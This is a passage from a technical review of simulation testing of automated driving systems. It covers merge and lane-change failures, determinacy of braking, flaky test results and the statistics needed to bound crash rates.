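| Irrational safety failure | Handles a tight gap, then crashes when there is more room | The inference fails. A safe run at a tight gap is no guarantee for longer gaps |
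| Irrational over-caution | Goes at a tight gap, then waits when there is more room | The inference fails for performance. The car is safe, but the tester can't predict when it will go |
| Overall failure | Has the same fault at every gap from a given starting state | There is no successful hard case to reason from |

The next table shows the merge and lane-change results. The percentages are shares of the test cases. The last column gives the number of starting states (combinations of the ego vehicle's position and speed).

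| System | Merge: transition failures | Merge: irrational safety failures | Lane change: transition failures | Lane change: irrational safety failures | Starting states in which it never changed lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | – | 29.4% | 3.9% | – |
| Autoware | 18.0% | – | – | – | 4 of 4 |
| Carla | 9.0% | – | 17.5% | – | 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | – | 10.5% | – | – |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 1.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% | – |
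| MILE | 9.5% | – | – | – | 2 of 2 |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | 4.2% | – | – | 2 of 2 |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | 4.9% | – | – | 2 of 2 |

Apollo was also the only system with irrational over-caution, which affected 12.7% of its merge cases. Its merge results list no irrational safety failures, even though the eight collisions at a 90 m rear gap fit the definition, because Apollo had merged safely with the same rear gap and less room ahead. The collisions fall between a row of cases where Apollo waited and a row where it went, so Li and colleagues probably counted them as transition failures. The boundary between the two categories isn't always clear, so a low figure for one may depend on how the testers classified borderline cases.

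#### Collisions at the switch from waiting to going

All eight systems had transition failures in merges. Li and colleagues suggest that systems overestimate the car's abilities at this point because the situation is rare and the decision requires calculating several distances and speeds precisely.

When merging from a standstill, MILE waited at rear gaps up to 7.5 m and merged safely at 12.5 m or more. At 10 m, it crashed in every run with a front gap of 40 m or more. When it started at 4 m/s, it had the same problem only at a rear gap of 7.5 m.

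The range of dangerous gaps can be narrow enough for a test to miss. When InterFuser started at 4 m/s, it mostly waited at a rear gap of 5 m and merged safely at 10 m, but at 7.5 m it usually pulled out too late for the arriving vehicle to stop. Testing only in 5 m steps would have skipped the 7.5 m gap and made InterFuser look much better.

This is also why the percentages aren't crash rates. MILE's 9.5% comes from one row in each of two grids. If the testers had added ten rows with long rear gaps, the percentage would have fallen without MILE driving any differently. Li and colleagues instead added cases where the verdict changed, which is a good way to find faults but raises the share of failures.

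For the same reason, the table is a poor basis for ranking the systems. LGSVL's 31.5% and Apollo's 0.8% are far enough apart to suggest a real difference in merging, since both systems faced similar ranges of speeds and gaps. But InterFuser's 5.1% doesn't show that it merges more safely than Autoware, at 18.0%, because the traffic around InterFuser was moving at 5 m/s.

A good result in one manoeuvre also does not guarantee a good result in the other. Apollo had the fewest transition failures in merges but the most in lane changes, at 29.4%. LGSVL did much better in lane changes than in merges.

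Crossing a main road at a yield sign produced far more failures than merging or changing lanes. Transition failures ranged from 47.5% to 71.5% in seven of the systems, and the eighth, LMDrive, had an overall safety failure in both starting states. But the crossing test is stricter, because it counts a violation whenever two vehicles are in the junction at once, even if they don't touch. The merge test has no equivalent rule.

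### Which systems never changed lanes

In the text of their 2025 summary, Li and colleagues report that Autoware, MILE and Transfuser failed to move during lane changes. Their table includes a fourth system, LMDrive, and the detailed results for LMDrive support this. Carla's driver also failed to change lanes from two of its four starting states. Only Apollo, LGSVL and InterFuser changed lanes from every starting state, and all three had collisions.

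The four systems that never changed lanes had no collisions in this test, so ranking by collision count alone would place them all above Apollo.

The systems didn't all have the same problem. Li and colleagues ran extra tests on MILE and LMDrive with no other traffic, on a route that required the outer lane, and neither system changed lanes. Both also failed to get past a single stationary car, at distances from 10 m to 100 m. Over-caution is a doubtful explanation for these failures, since it implies an ability to change lanes that neither system showed in these tests.

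The test is partly responsible for Transfuser's result. The car started at 4 m/s with a stationary vehicle 1.9 m ahead in its own lane, which is its braking distance at that speed. Further experiments showed that Transfuser can't change lanes when a stationary vehicle is less than 45 m ahead, so it was bound to wait in every test case, whatever the gaps in the other lane. That is still a serious limitation, and InterFuser changed lanes from the same distance. But the result doesn't show how Transfuser judges a gap when it has enough room to start the manoeuvre.

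Autoware's cautious lane-change formula is an obvious possible explanation for its results, but probably not a complete one. The tests included rear gaps of up to 320 m, more than the roughly 263 m the formula requires at 10 m/s.

### When success in a hard case proves little

Testing the tightest gaps first saves work only if a system is rational, meaning that when it passes a case, it passes every easier version too. Li and colleagues counted five of the eight systems as irrational, namely Apollo and all four end-to-end systems. MILE's irrational failures occurred only at traffic lights, so it behaved consistently in merges.

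Transfuser had the strangest results. In merges from a standstill with a rear gap of 15 m, it had no collisions when the front vehicle was 400 m or 480 m past the merge point, but every run at 440 m ended in a collision. The same happened with a rear gap of 25 m. Nothing in the traffic rules or the car's braking ability distinguishes 440 m from the other distances, so a tester could hardly have predicted the collisions there.

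In these runs, Transfuser merged safely, but the arriving vehicle then failed to keep a safe distance and ran into it. Several of InterFuser's unexpected collisions were similar. The ego vehicle merged and stopped behind the front vehicle, and the arriving vehicle ran into it. Both cars ran the same software, so these are still faults in that software, but in how it follows another car rather than how it chooses a gap. Some of these collisions might not have happened with a different driver in the arriving vehicle.

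Driving systems can also behave irrationally by reacting to something irrelevant. Li and colleagues placed one arriving vehicle 35 m from the merge point, and LMDrive merged ahead of it. When they added a second vehicle at 45 m, LMDrive waited for both to pass, even though a car that can merge ahead of the first vehicle will also be ahead of the second. In earlier tests, rotating a whole scene on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged, could make a system fail a test it had passed.

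These results weaken the argument that a few basic cases can stand for many. If a driving system responds to vehicles that shouldn't matter, it may succeed in a scene without them but fail when they are present.

Traffic lights provided the clearest example of a failure that appeared in an easy case but not in a hard one. InterFuser did almost perfectly in critical cases where the light turned yellow as the car approached, and MILE got through most of them safely. Li and colleagues then found that both systems would drive through a steady red light, so their good results may have come from ignoring the lights altogether.

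Three of the four modular systems had no irrational safety failures, while all four end-to-end systems had some. Part of the difference could come from the method, because the researchers switched off sources of randomness in the modular systems but ran each end-to-end case five times, which gave rare failures more chances to appear. InterFuser's unexpected merge collisions mostly occurred in one run out of five. Transfuser's collisions at 440 m were too consistent to explain this way.

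A rational system can also be unsafe. LGSVL had the highest share of transition failures in merges, though none were irrational. It crashed more often than Apollo in the merge tests, but its failures were easier to predict because once a tester had found gaps at which it merged safely, longer gaps were safe too.

### When a restart changes the outcome

A second shortcut is to assume that if a car completes a merge safely from, say, 17.3 m away, it can also complete the merge from every point it passed through on the way, at the speed it had there. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*. Unlike a deterministic system, which responds the same way every time, a determinate system may choose between waiting and going, but it must carry out its choice in the same way if a test restarts it halfway through.

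Braking is the simplest example. If a car always brakes at a constant rate $b$, its stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop, whether it was holding that speed or had already slowed from 20 m/s.

Apollo doesn't brake at a constant rate, so it needs less road to stop from 15 m/s when it is already braking. In a test where it stopped successfully from 20 m/s, it had 20.4 m left when it had slowed to 15 m/s. If a new test started it at 15 m/s with the same 20.4 m, it would hit the obstacle. A tester therefore can't conclude from the first test that 20.4 m is always enough at 15 m/s.

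Li and colleagues found the same effect in two other modular systems:

| System | Needed from a steady 15 m/s | Needed at 15 m/s when already braking from 20 m/s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 31.7 m | 20.4 m | 11.3 m |
| Autoware | 29.8 m | 23.6 m | 6.2 m |
| Carla | 15.8 m | 13.8 m | 2.0 m |

The difference grows with speed. Apollo needs 26.0 m more when it starts at 27.5 m/s (99 km/h) than when it reaches that speed while braking from 30 m/s. Autoware needs 22.1 m more. Of the eight systems, only LGSVL had determinate braking.

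Whether this is a defect is debatable. The brakes on a real car also take time to build up force, and a car that is already braking is in a different physical state from one that isn't. If the starting state included how hard the car was braking, Apollo's two distances would belong to different states and would contradict each other less. But testers would then need more than position and speed to define a test case, and each added variable would multiply the number of cases to cover.

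None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, which is more worrying for merges. Li and colleagues give an example with Carla's driver at a junction with a yield sign. The ego vehicle started 11.05 m from the junction at 5 m/s, with the arriving vehicle 27.6 m away, and crossed safely. After travelling 2.7 m, it was going 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 m away. When the researchers started a new run from exactly these conditions, the driver accelerated less and the two vehicles collided.

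In a merge, accelerating less would delay the car and give the arriving vehicle time to catch up. Accelerating more would bring the car to the merge point too fast to stop behind the front vehicle. A successful merge is therefore evidence only about that run's starting state.

#### What testers would gain

If a system were rational, the tester would need to test fewer gaps at each speed. If it were also determinate, the tester could start every run at the greatest distance from which the manoeuvre begins, because success there would cover the later stages.

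Testers could check fewer speeds under a third assumption, that a faster start always gets the car to the merge point sooner and at a higher speed. They could then test two speeds and draw a conclusion about those in between. The slower speed sets the rear gap and the faster one sets the front gap. In Apollo's lane-change calculation, for example, the rear gap is 89.5 m at 10 m/s and the front gap is 31.7 m at 15 m/s. With gaps at least that long, a safe lane change should exist at any speed from 10 to 15 m/s. Some usable combinations with shorter gaps would remain untested, but testers could reduce their number by choosing speeds closer together.

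None of the eight systems fully met these conditions, since none was determinate when accelerating. Li and colleagues recommend that developers build in both properties from the start. For braking and acceleration, they propose a fixed rule that calculates each movement from the current state alone. They think a modular system can be made rational, at least in theory, but find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system. LGSVL's results give some support to their view of modular systems, since its driver was rational in these tests and determinate when braking.

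### How far the results carry

The results apply to particular versions of research and open-source software. A later version could have fixed the 90 m fault in Apollo's merges, or introduced another at a different gap, so these figures can't replace a test of the version someone intends to use. The results are also weak evidence about commercial cars, whose developers may use different software, sensors and limits on when the system can operate.

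Low speed is the biggest limitation for the end-to-end systems. At 4 to 6.5 m/s, a car and an arriving vehicle running the same software can both stop within a few metres. Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds may hide faults that would appear at higher speeds. Transfuser's top speed is lower than that of many cyclists, and on an 80 km/h road the arriving vehicle would be closing on it at about 18 m/s. Its successful merges with a rear gap of 35 m don't show that it could merge safely on such a road, because the arriving vehicle would cover 35 m in 1.6 s.

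## Running the same test again

Li and colleagues ran one of InterFuser's merge test cases five times without changing it. The car started from a standstill with a rear gap of 11.3 m and a front gap of 400 m. It merged safely in two runs and waited safely in one. In another run, InterFuser drove into the arriving vehicle, and in the remaining run the arriving vehicle ran into InterFuser.

Software testers call a test *flaky* if it passes in some runs and fails in others with no change to the test or the software. The underlying problem is *non-determinism*, meaning that one test case can lead to several outcomes. Apollo's merge grid has one verdict per cell, so a reader can't tell whether a second run would have ended the same way.

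### Where the differences come from

Much of the variation starts in the simulator. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin recorded the driving system's inputs and outputs 20 times per simulated second and looked for the first difference between two runs of the same scenario. In Carla, the runs differed in all 220 scenarios. In 217 of them, the difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor data, less than a fifth of a second after the start. The driving system had hardly done anything by then, so the most likely source is the way Carla sets up a scenario. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator that they paired with a different driving system, the runs differed in only 71 of 1,500 scenarios.

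Small differences then grow. Osikowicz and colleagues scored the similarity of two runs from 0 to 1, and the average in Carla fell below 0.1 after 12 simulated seconds. The score makes the runs look more different than they were because it multiplies together the similarities of all the steps so far. Twelve seconds contain 480 sets of sensor data and commands, so even if each set were 99.5% similar to its counterpart in the other run, the score would fall to 0.09. MetaDrive's runs still scored 0.954 after two minutes.

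Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, had already found that Carla's runs diverged from identical starting conditions. Carla uses a game engine, which does many jobs at once, such as drawing images and moving objects, because speed matters more in a game than exact repetition. These jobs can finish in a different order each time, and the order can change even a simple sum because a computer rounds after each addition. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel tasks as causes of flaky simulations.

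Timing inside the driving system can also change the result. Apollo's modules each run at their own pace and publish their results for the others to use. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that Apollo's planning module always produces the same plan from the same input. During a live run, however, the module uses the latest messages it has received, so a message that arrives slightly late isn't used until the next cycle. In one of their scenarios, another car was waiting at a red light. Apollo stopped well behind it in 16 of 20 runs. In the collision they describe, Apollo pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on and hit the other car.

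Some driving systems also contain deliberate randomness. The drivers built into Carla and LGSVL draw some of their parameters at random from a fixed range. A *random seed* is the number that starts a sequence of random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. For the 2024 tests, Li and colleagues set Carla's seed to 1 and LGSVL's aggression parameter to 1. They also switched off Apollo's option to run tasks in parallel and made Autoware's modules run in a strict order.

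These settings make a result reproducible, which helps in finding the fault behind it. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that, for Autoware, the strict order produces only one of the system's possible behaviours. The same caution applies to the other three. A different seed or different timing could turn a safe merge in the 2024 grids into a collision, or the reverse.

Learned components probably enlarge small differences more often than they create them. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, but a system that drives from camera images gets slightly different input each time. In MetaDrive, where the driving system was a small neural network, the first difference between runs came from the driving system in only 9 of the 71 scenarios. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two drivers over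 three runs of a hard-braking scenario. The rule-based driver drove at identical speeds each time, while the driver that had learned by trial and error varied substantially.

Training adds a separate kind of variation, because two networks trained on the same data from different seeds drive differently. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) deals with both kinds by training three networks for each design, evaluating each one nine times and averaging the scores. That works for comparing designs, but someone testing a particular car needs to run that car's network repeatedly, since an average over three networks could hide one that fails often.

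On a test track, nobody can repeat a case exactly. Suppose a test of a lane change at 10 m/s specifies a rear gap of 89.5 m and an arriving vehicle at 80 km/h. If that vehicle is 1 km/h too fast, the ego vehicle needs about 1.6 m more room. If it also arrives 0.1 s early, the gap is 2.2 m shorter. Together, these errors make the case almost 4 m tighter, and a difference of 5 m was enough to change Apollo's decision on the slip road. Tyre grip, brake temperature and the light falling on the cameras can also change between runs.

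### Five runs of each merge

Li and colleagues repeated the end-to-end tests because Carla could produce different sensor data for the same situation. These are some of InterFuser's results for merges from a standstill:

| Front gap | Rear gap 5 m | Rear gap 11.3 m | Rear gap 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 5 waits | 3 safe merges, 2 collisions | 5 safe merges |
| 240 m | 5 waits | 4 waits, 1 collision | 4 safe merges, 1 collision |
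| 400 m | 5 waits | 2 safe merges, 1 wait, 2 collisions | 5 safe merges |
| 440 m | 5 waits | 2 waits, 3 collisions | 4 safe merges, 1 collision |
| 480 m | 5 waits | 3 waits, 2 safe merges | 5 safe merges |

The middle column, with a rear gap of 11.3 m, is the boundary between waiting and going. Repeated runs gave mixed verdicts at all 12 front gaps, from 80 m to 520 m, and included a collision at 10 of them. The front gap makes no obvious difference, so InterFuser's decision here seems to depend on details too small to appear in the test case.

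Results are easier to interpret when they separate how often a system attempts a manoeuvre from how often it succeeds. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) does this for driving through passages of twelve widths, reporting the share of runs in which a system attempts the passage and the share in which it gets through without contact. In InterFuser's 65 runs at 11.3 m with a front gap of at least 40 m, it waited 25 times, merged safely 21 times and collided 19 times. If each collision counts as an attempt, InterFuser tried to merge in 40 runs and succeeded in about half of them. Its collision rate over all 65 runs, 29%, would make its judgement look better than that, because it includes the 25 runs in which it waited.

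Further from the boundary, at rear gaps of 15, 20 and 25 m, InterFuser collided in four of 195 runs. Each collision happened in a different case, and the other four runs of that case were safe. These collisions are among the irrational safety failures in the earlier comparison.

The collisions are real, but their positions in the grid may be due to chance. If all 39 of these cases had the same 2% risk of failure on each run, we would expect about four of them to show a failure in five runs each, which is what happened. The collision at a front gap of 240 m therefore doesn't show that 240 m is more dangerous than 200 m. The results are also weak evidence that InterFuser handles hard cases better than easy ones, since the harder case might have failed on a sixth run.

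Transfuser's collisions at a front gap of 440 m are too consistent for that explanation. It collided in 14 of 15 runs at the same three rear gaps, but in none of the 30 runs at 400 m and 480 m.

MILE's verdict was the same in all five runs of every merge. But when the car started from a standstill at traffic lights, it could clear the junction in time in one run and fail to in another run of the same case.

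InterFuser's lane changes were inconsistent over a wider range than its merges. The critical rear gap was 19.2 m, yet 11 of 75 runs at 25 m ended in a collision, and none did at 30 m and above. A tester who stopped refining the grid just above the critical gap would have missed collisions at larger gaps.

### What a series of passes can rule out

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is

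$$(1-p)^n$$

A car that fails one run in ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row ($0.9^5 = 0.59$), so a five-run test will miss this fault more often than it finds it.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a series of passes. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is the rate at which such a series would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

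If a car passes all five runs of a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its crash rate is 45%. Five passes out of five therefore rule out a crash rate of 50% at that confidence level, but not one of 40%.

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
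| 29 | 10% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost none |

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports an average of 12 minutes for one simulated run with Transfuser. At that speed, running a single test case 59 times takes nearly 12 hours, and running it 299 times takes nearly 60 hours.

One failure raises the total number of runs needed to rule out a 5% failure rate from 59 to 93. Restarting the count after each failure doesn't work, because a car with a 5% failure rate will eventually pass 59 times in a row if the tester keeps trying.

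One valid run with a collision is enough to establish a fault, because a critical case always has a safe way through. The collision rate remains uncertain even after several runs. For example, two collisions in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

#### Repeats with a fixed seed

The formula assumes that each run is an independent random sample. If the seed, the timing and everything else are fixed, every later run repeats the first. In that case, 299 passes confirm that the set-up is reproducible but give no more information about the failure rate than one pass.

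To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to vary the conditions that would vary in real use, such as the timing of modules, the noise in the sensor data and the exact starting positions. The estimate depends on how much the tester varies them. If InterFuser fails in 2% of runs because of small differences in Carla's sensor data, its failure rate with a real camera in the rain could be much higher or lower.

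### When neighbouring cases can share their runs

Pooling similar cases gives a larger sample. InterFuser's lane changes at rear gaps of 30, 35 and 40 m add up to 225 runs without a collision. Assuming all 45 cases have the same failure rate, that rate is below 1.3% at 95% confidence.

That condition matters because each case still has only five passes. If one of the 45 had a 30% failure rate, it would still pass all five runs about one time in six. Transfuser's results include such isolated bad cases. Pooling its runs at front gaps of 400, 440 and 480 m would give 14 collisions in 45 runs, or 31%, which is not the collision rate at any of the three distances.

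Pooling cases is reasonable when the system makes the same decision in every case, the failures happen in the same way, and they are spread no more unevenly than chance would produce. InterFuser's merges at rear gaps of 15 to 25 m roughly meet these conditions. Together they had four collisions in 195 runs, a failure rate of 2%, with a 95% range of about 0.6% to 5%. The tester should choose which cases to pool before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to set the group's limits so that they leave out a collision.

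*Beyond Infraction Scores* is more cautious. It pools runs with different seeds, but only within one version of a scenario, and gives an uncertainty range for the boundary at which a system starts to fail. The range comes from a *bootstrap*, in which a program repeatedly draws random samples from the completed runs, recalculates the boundary each time and records how much it changes.

Resampling works well when the runs disagree, but the range can be far too narrow when they all agree, because resampling three passes can only produce three passes. One driver in *Beyond Infraction Scores* had the same boundary with all three seeds. That is encouraging, but at any one width, three passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

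### How common flaky tests are

In an early study, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler and colleagues (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of their test cases were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure. They discarded those cases.

Amini and colleagues ran each randomly generated test ten times, using 1,000 tests for most set-ups and 100 for Transfuser. The table gives the share of tests whose pass or fail verdict changed between runs. They found that this share depended heavily on the simulator, the driving system and the requirement.

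| Set-up | Staying in lane | Keeping a distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Pylot, a modular system, in Carla | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Transfuser in Carla | 40% | 4% |
| Built-in driver of the BeamNG simulator | 66.9% | 74.4% |
| BeamNG, simple lane-keeping test with no other vehicles | 0.9% | – |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver. The simple test leaves out other vehicles, weather and time of day, and almost all the changes in verdict between runs disappear. Low figures from lane-keeping tests therefore don't show that merging tests will give the same verdict each time.

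A test can also give the same verdict on every run while its measurements vary widely. Amini and colleagues call it *hard* flakiness when the verdict changes and *soft* flakiness when only the underlying measurement does. Soft flakiness is the difference between the largest and smallest values across runs. If the closest distance to another car is 0.5 m in one run and 6 m in the next, both runs pass, but the first was nearly a collision.

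Osikowicz and colleagues found more flakiness in Carla with TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser. They ran each scenario ten times, and 96 of 220 (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 had three or more different outcomes. In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 were flaky. The Carla figure is based on a broad definition of flakiness, which includes scenarios where the car breaks the same rule once in one run and twice in the next. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. Part of that variation may come from a known fault in this Carla version's collision detection.

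One of their flakiest scenarios was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, which had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car pulled ahead of the ego vehicle and moved across, causing a severe collision that stopped the ego vehicle. In another, the other car was still behind the ego vehicle when it moved across. The collision was milder, and the ego vehicle finished its route. These runs used the same scenario file, but the other car behaved differently, so they weren't really the same test. Under the 2025 definition by Li and colleagues, they would be separate test cases.

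#### Which collisions come back

Huai and colleagues began with 658 simulated collisions involving Apollo, produced by eight tools that search for dangerous scenarios. They ran each scenario nine more times. In any one rerun, 86% to 91% of the collisions happened again, but only 471, or 72%, happened in all nine.

If every collision had the same 88% chance of recurring, only about a third would have appeared in all nine reruns. Most did, so the group must be a mixture of repeatable and unstable collisions. The other 187 recurred about 50% to 68% of the time. A single rerun is a poor way to tell repeatable collisions from unstable ones, because more than half of the unstable ones would recur too.

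These figures cover scenarios that had already produced a collision, so they don't show how many apparently safe scenarios would have failed on a second run. Amini and colleagues provide some evidence of this. In a random search with Pylot, they found 19 tests that broke the distance requirement when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. An increase is expected because ten runs give a car more chances to fail, but it shows how many failures a single run can miss.

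#### Whether to discard them

Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten runs of each of 40 flaky tests to see whether the failures were simulator glitches, which would be a reason to throw the tests out. Only one test showed something physically impossible, with the streets disappearing and the car no longer on the ground. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences between runs, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

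So most of these tests deserved investigation. Discarding them would be especially harmful for merging, because mixed verdicts are concentrated where the car switches from waiting to going. Removing the flaky cases from InterFuser's grid would eliminate almost all of the row with an 11.3 m rear gap, and the system would then appear to change neatly from waiting to safe merging.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) offers a less drastic filter, which runs each test in more than one simulator and searches for failures common to all of them. Such a failure is less likely to be a quirk of one simulator. The filter could still reject a real fault that occurs only occasionally, because the fault might not appear in every simulator.

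When the goal is to repair a known fault, Huai and colleagues avoid the problem by recording the messages that reached Apollo's planner and feeding them back to it later. Every replay reproduced the faulty plan, in all 658 cases. A developer can then check whether a software change removes that plan. Replays can't be used to estimate how often the fault would occur, because they remove the timing variation that made the fault occasional.

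Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from one run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers' F1 scores were between 82% and 96% in three set-ups. A tester with limited computing time could use the predictions to choose which tests to rerun, though a test that looks stable may still fail on rare runs.

### Repeat rules on the track

Track tests cost too much for anyone to run one case 59 times, so official protocols require fewer runs. For example, United Nations Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, requires a car to pass two runs of each scenario and allows a third run if one of the first two fails. It also limits failed runs to 10% of all car-to-car runs. NHTSA's earlier consumer tests of emergency braking required five passes in seven trials.

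The effect of such rules depends on how often the car really fails. The table shows a car's chance of passing one scenario if the separate 10% limit is ignored.

| Rule | Car fails 10% of runs | Car fails 20% of runs | Car fails 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Two passes in up to three runs | 97% | 90% | 50% |
| Five passes in seven runs | 97% | 85% | 23% |
| Five passes in five runs | 59% | 33% | 3% |

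A fairly reliable car is more likely to pass under either official rule than on a single run, which protects the manufacturer from an unlucky run. The five-out-of-seven rule is also better than a single run at catching a car that fails half the time. Neither rule is good at catching a car that fails one run in five. The United Nations limit on total failures would probably catch such a car if it were that unreliable in every scenario, but not if the fault affected only one.

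Such leniency is easier to defend for emergency braking, which backs up a human driver, than for an automated driving system. A self-driving car that misjudged one tight merge in five would be unacceptable. A single avoidable collision in a valid test should therefore lead to an investigation, regardless of the results of the other runs.

Tolerances matter as much as the number of runs. A protocol has to specify how far speeds and positions may stray from the planned values before a run becomes invalid. The tester repeats an invalid run and doesn't count it as a failure. This is fair as long as the tester judges validity from the recorded speeds and positions, before considering whether the car passed. If testers check the tolerances only after a collision, they will discard more failures than passes.

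A valid run may still be easier than planned. If the arriving vehicle is 2 m too far away, a pass is evidence about the larger gap. The measured values are therefore more useful than the planned ones near the boundary.

### How to report a repeated case

1. **Set the number of runs in advance.** Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of at least 30 scenarios as a first check, and more where several outcomes appear. Ten passes still allow a failure rate of 26%, so a claim about a lower rate needs more runs.
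2. **List what was fixed and what varied.** For a simulation, this includes the seeds, the module timing, the software versions and the computer. For a track test, it includes the measured speed and position of every vehicle in each run.
3. **Count every verdict separately.** Waiting, merging safely and colliding shouldn't be combined into one pass rate. Invalid runs belong in the report too, with the reason for excluding them.
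4. **Give the uncertainty with the failure rate.** "No collisions in five runs" should come with the 45% limit.
5. **Report the closest approach in each run.** The smallest gap or lowest TTC can reveal a near miss behind a stable verdict.
6. **Keep the recording of every failure.** Someone else can then check which vehicle hit which, and whether the movement was physically possible.
7. **Show neighbouring cases individually before pooling them.** A reader can then see whether the failures are scattered or confined to one distance.

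The entry for InterFuser's merge with an 11.3 m rear gap and a 400 m front gap would list five runs with varying sensor data, of which two ended in safe merges, one in a safe wait and two in collisions. The collision rate would be 40%, with a 95% range of 5% to 85%.

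## From test results to an expected crash rate

InterFuser's 40% collision rate applies to a single merge test. Its crash rate in traffic would also depend on how often it encountered that merge and every other one. Test sets contain a far larger share of hard cases than traffic does, so the share of failed tests can be hundreds of times higher than the failure rate on the road.

Suppose that 1 lane change in 1,000 is tight, with gaps close to the critical values. System A fails in 10% of tight lane changes and 0.01% of the rest. In traffic, it fails in

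$$0.001 \times 10\% + 0.999 \times 0.01\% \approx 0.02\%$$

of all lane changes. If the car changes lanes once every 5 miles, that is one failure in about 25,000 miles. In a test set where half the cases are tight, the same system fails 5% of the time.

Dividing every test result by 250 wouldn't solve the problem, because the ratio differs between systems. System B is better than System A in tight lane changes and worse in ordinary ones:

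| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in tight lane changes | 10% | 5% |
| Failures in other lane changes | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Failures in a test set that is half tight cases | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Failures in traffic | 0.020% | 0.035% |

System B looks twice as good in the test set, but it fails nearly twice as often in traffic because ordinary lane changes are much more common there.

The way testers choose their cases can greatly change the result. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial driving system for trucks in a simulated cut-in, adding errors to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. They kept the software and the manoeuvre the same but chose the errors in three ways. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Errors from a program that had learned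 to choose harmful ones caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Errors from another program, which looked for more likely and more varied failures, caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs.

None of these figures, including the zero, is a crash rate. The random errors came from an assumed upper limit on sensor error, and no one had measured how often a real truck makes such errors.

### Counting crashes over distance

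The direct way to find a crash rate is to drive and count the crashes. Li and colleagues note that the car industry favours statistical evaluation based on long real or simulated drives, whereas short critical tests help find the causes of failures.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, calculated how long those drives would have to be. They began with a fleet that never fails. If $R$ is the chance of completing a mile without a failure and $C$ is the confidence level, the fleet must drive

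$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

miles. This is the formula for a series of passes in a repeated test, with miles in place of runs. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death.

A real fleet will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure a rate and to show an improvement on human drivers:

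| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, and a rate no higher than this | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate like this, measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover about 22 million miles a year. At that rate, the 275 million miles would take 12.5 years and the 11 billion about 500 years. Comparing reported crashes would take about three years.

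The last row assumes that the fleet is 20% safer and gives it an 80% chance of showing this. If it were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles to show a lower death rate. The calculation also treats the human rate as exactly known, although the rate changes from year to year and many minor crashes go unreported. Allowing for that uncertainty would make the distances longer. The formulas assume that the risk per mile stays the same, so strictly speaking, the mile count would have to start again from zero after a software update that changed how the car drives.

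The required distances are longer for a single type of crash. In the 2004 US data, lane-change crashes made up 5.69% of the total. At 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, that is about 11 lane-change crashes. The imaginary fleet would need to drive about 28 million miles without one to show that it matches that rate, which would take 15 months. Showing a 20% improvement would take about 1.1 billion miles, or 52 years.

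Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and commercial fleets have since driven far more. But a developer who wants to estimate a new system's crash rate before putting it on the road can't wait for those miles to accumulate.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* is a way to estimate the rate of a rare event from a test set full of hard cases. The tester draws hard cases more often than they occur in traffic, then reduces the weight of each result to compensate:

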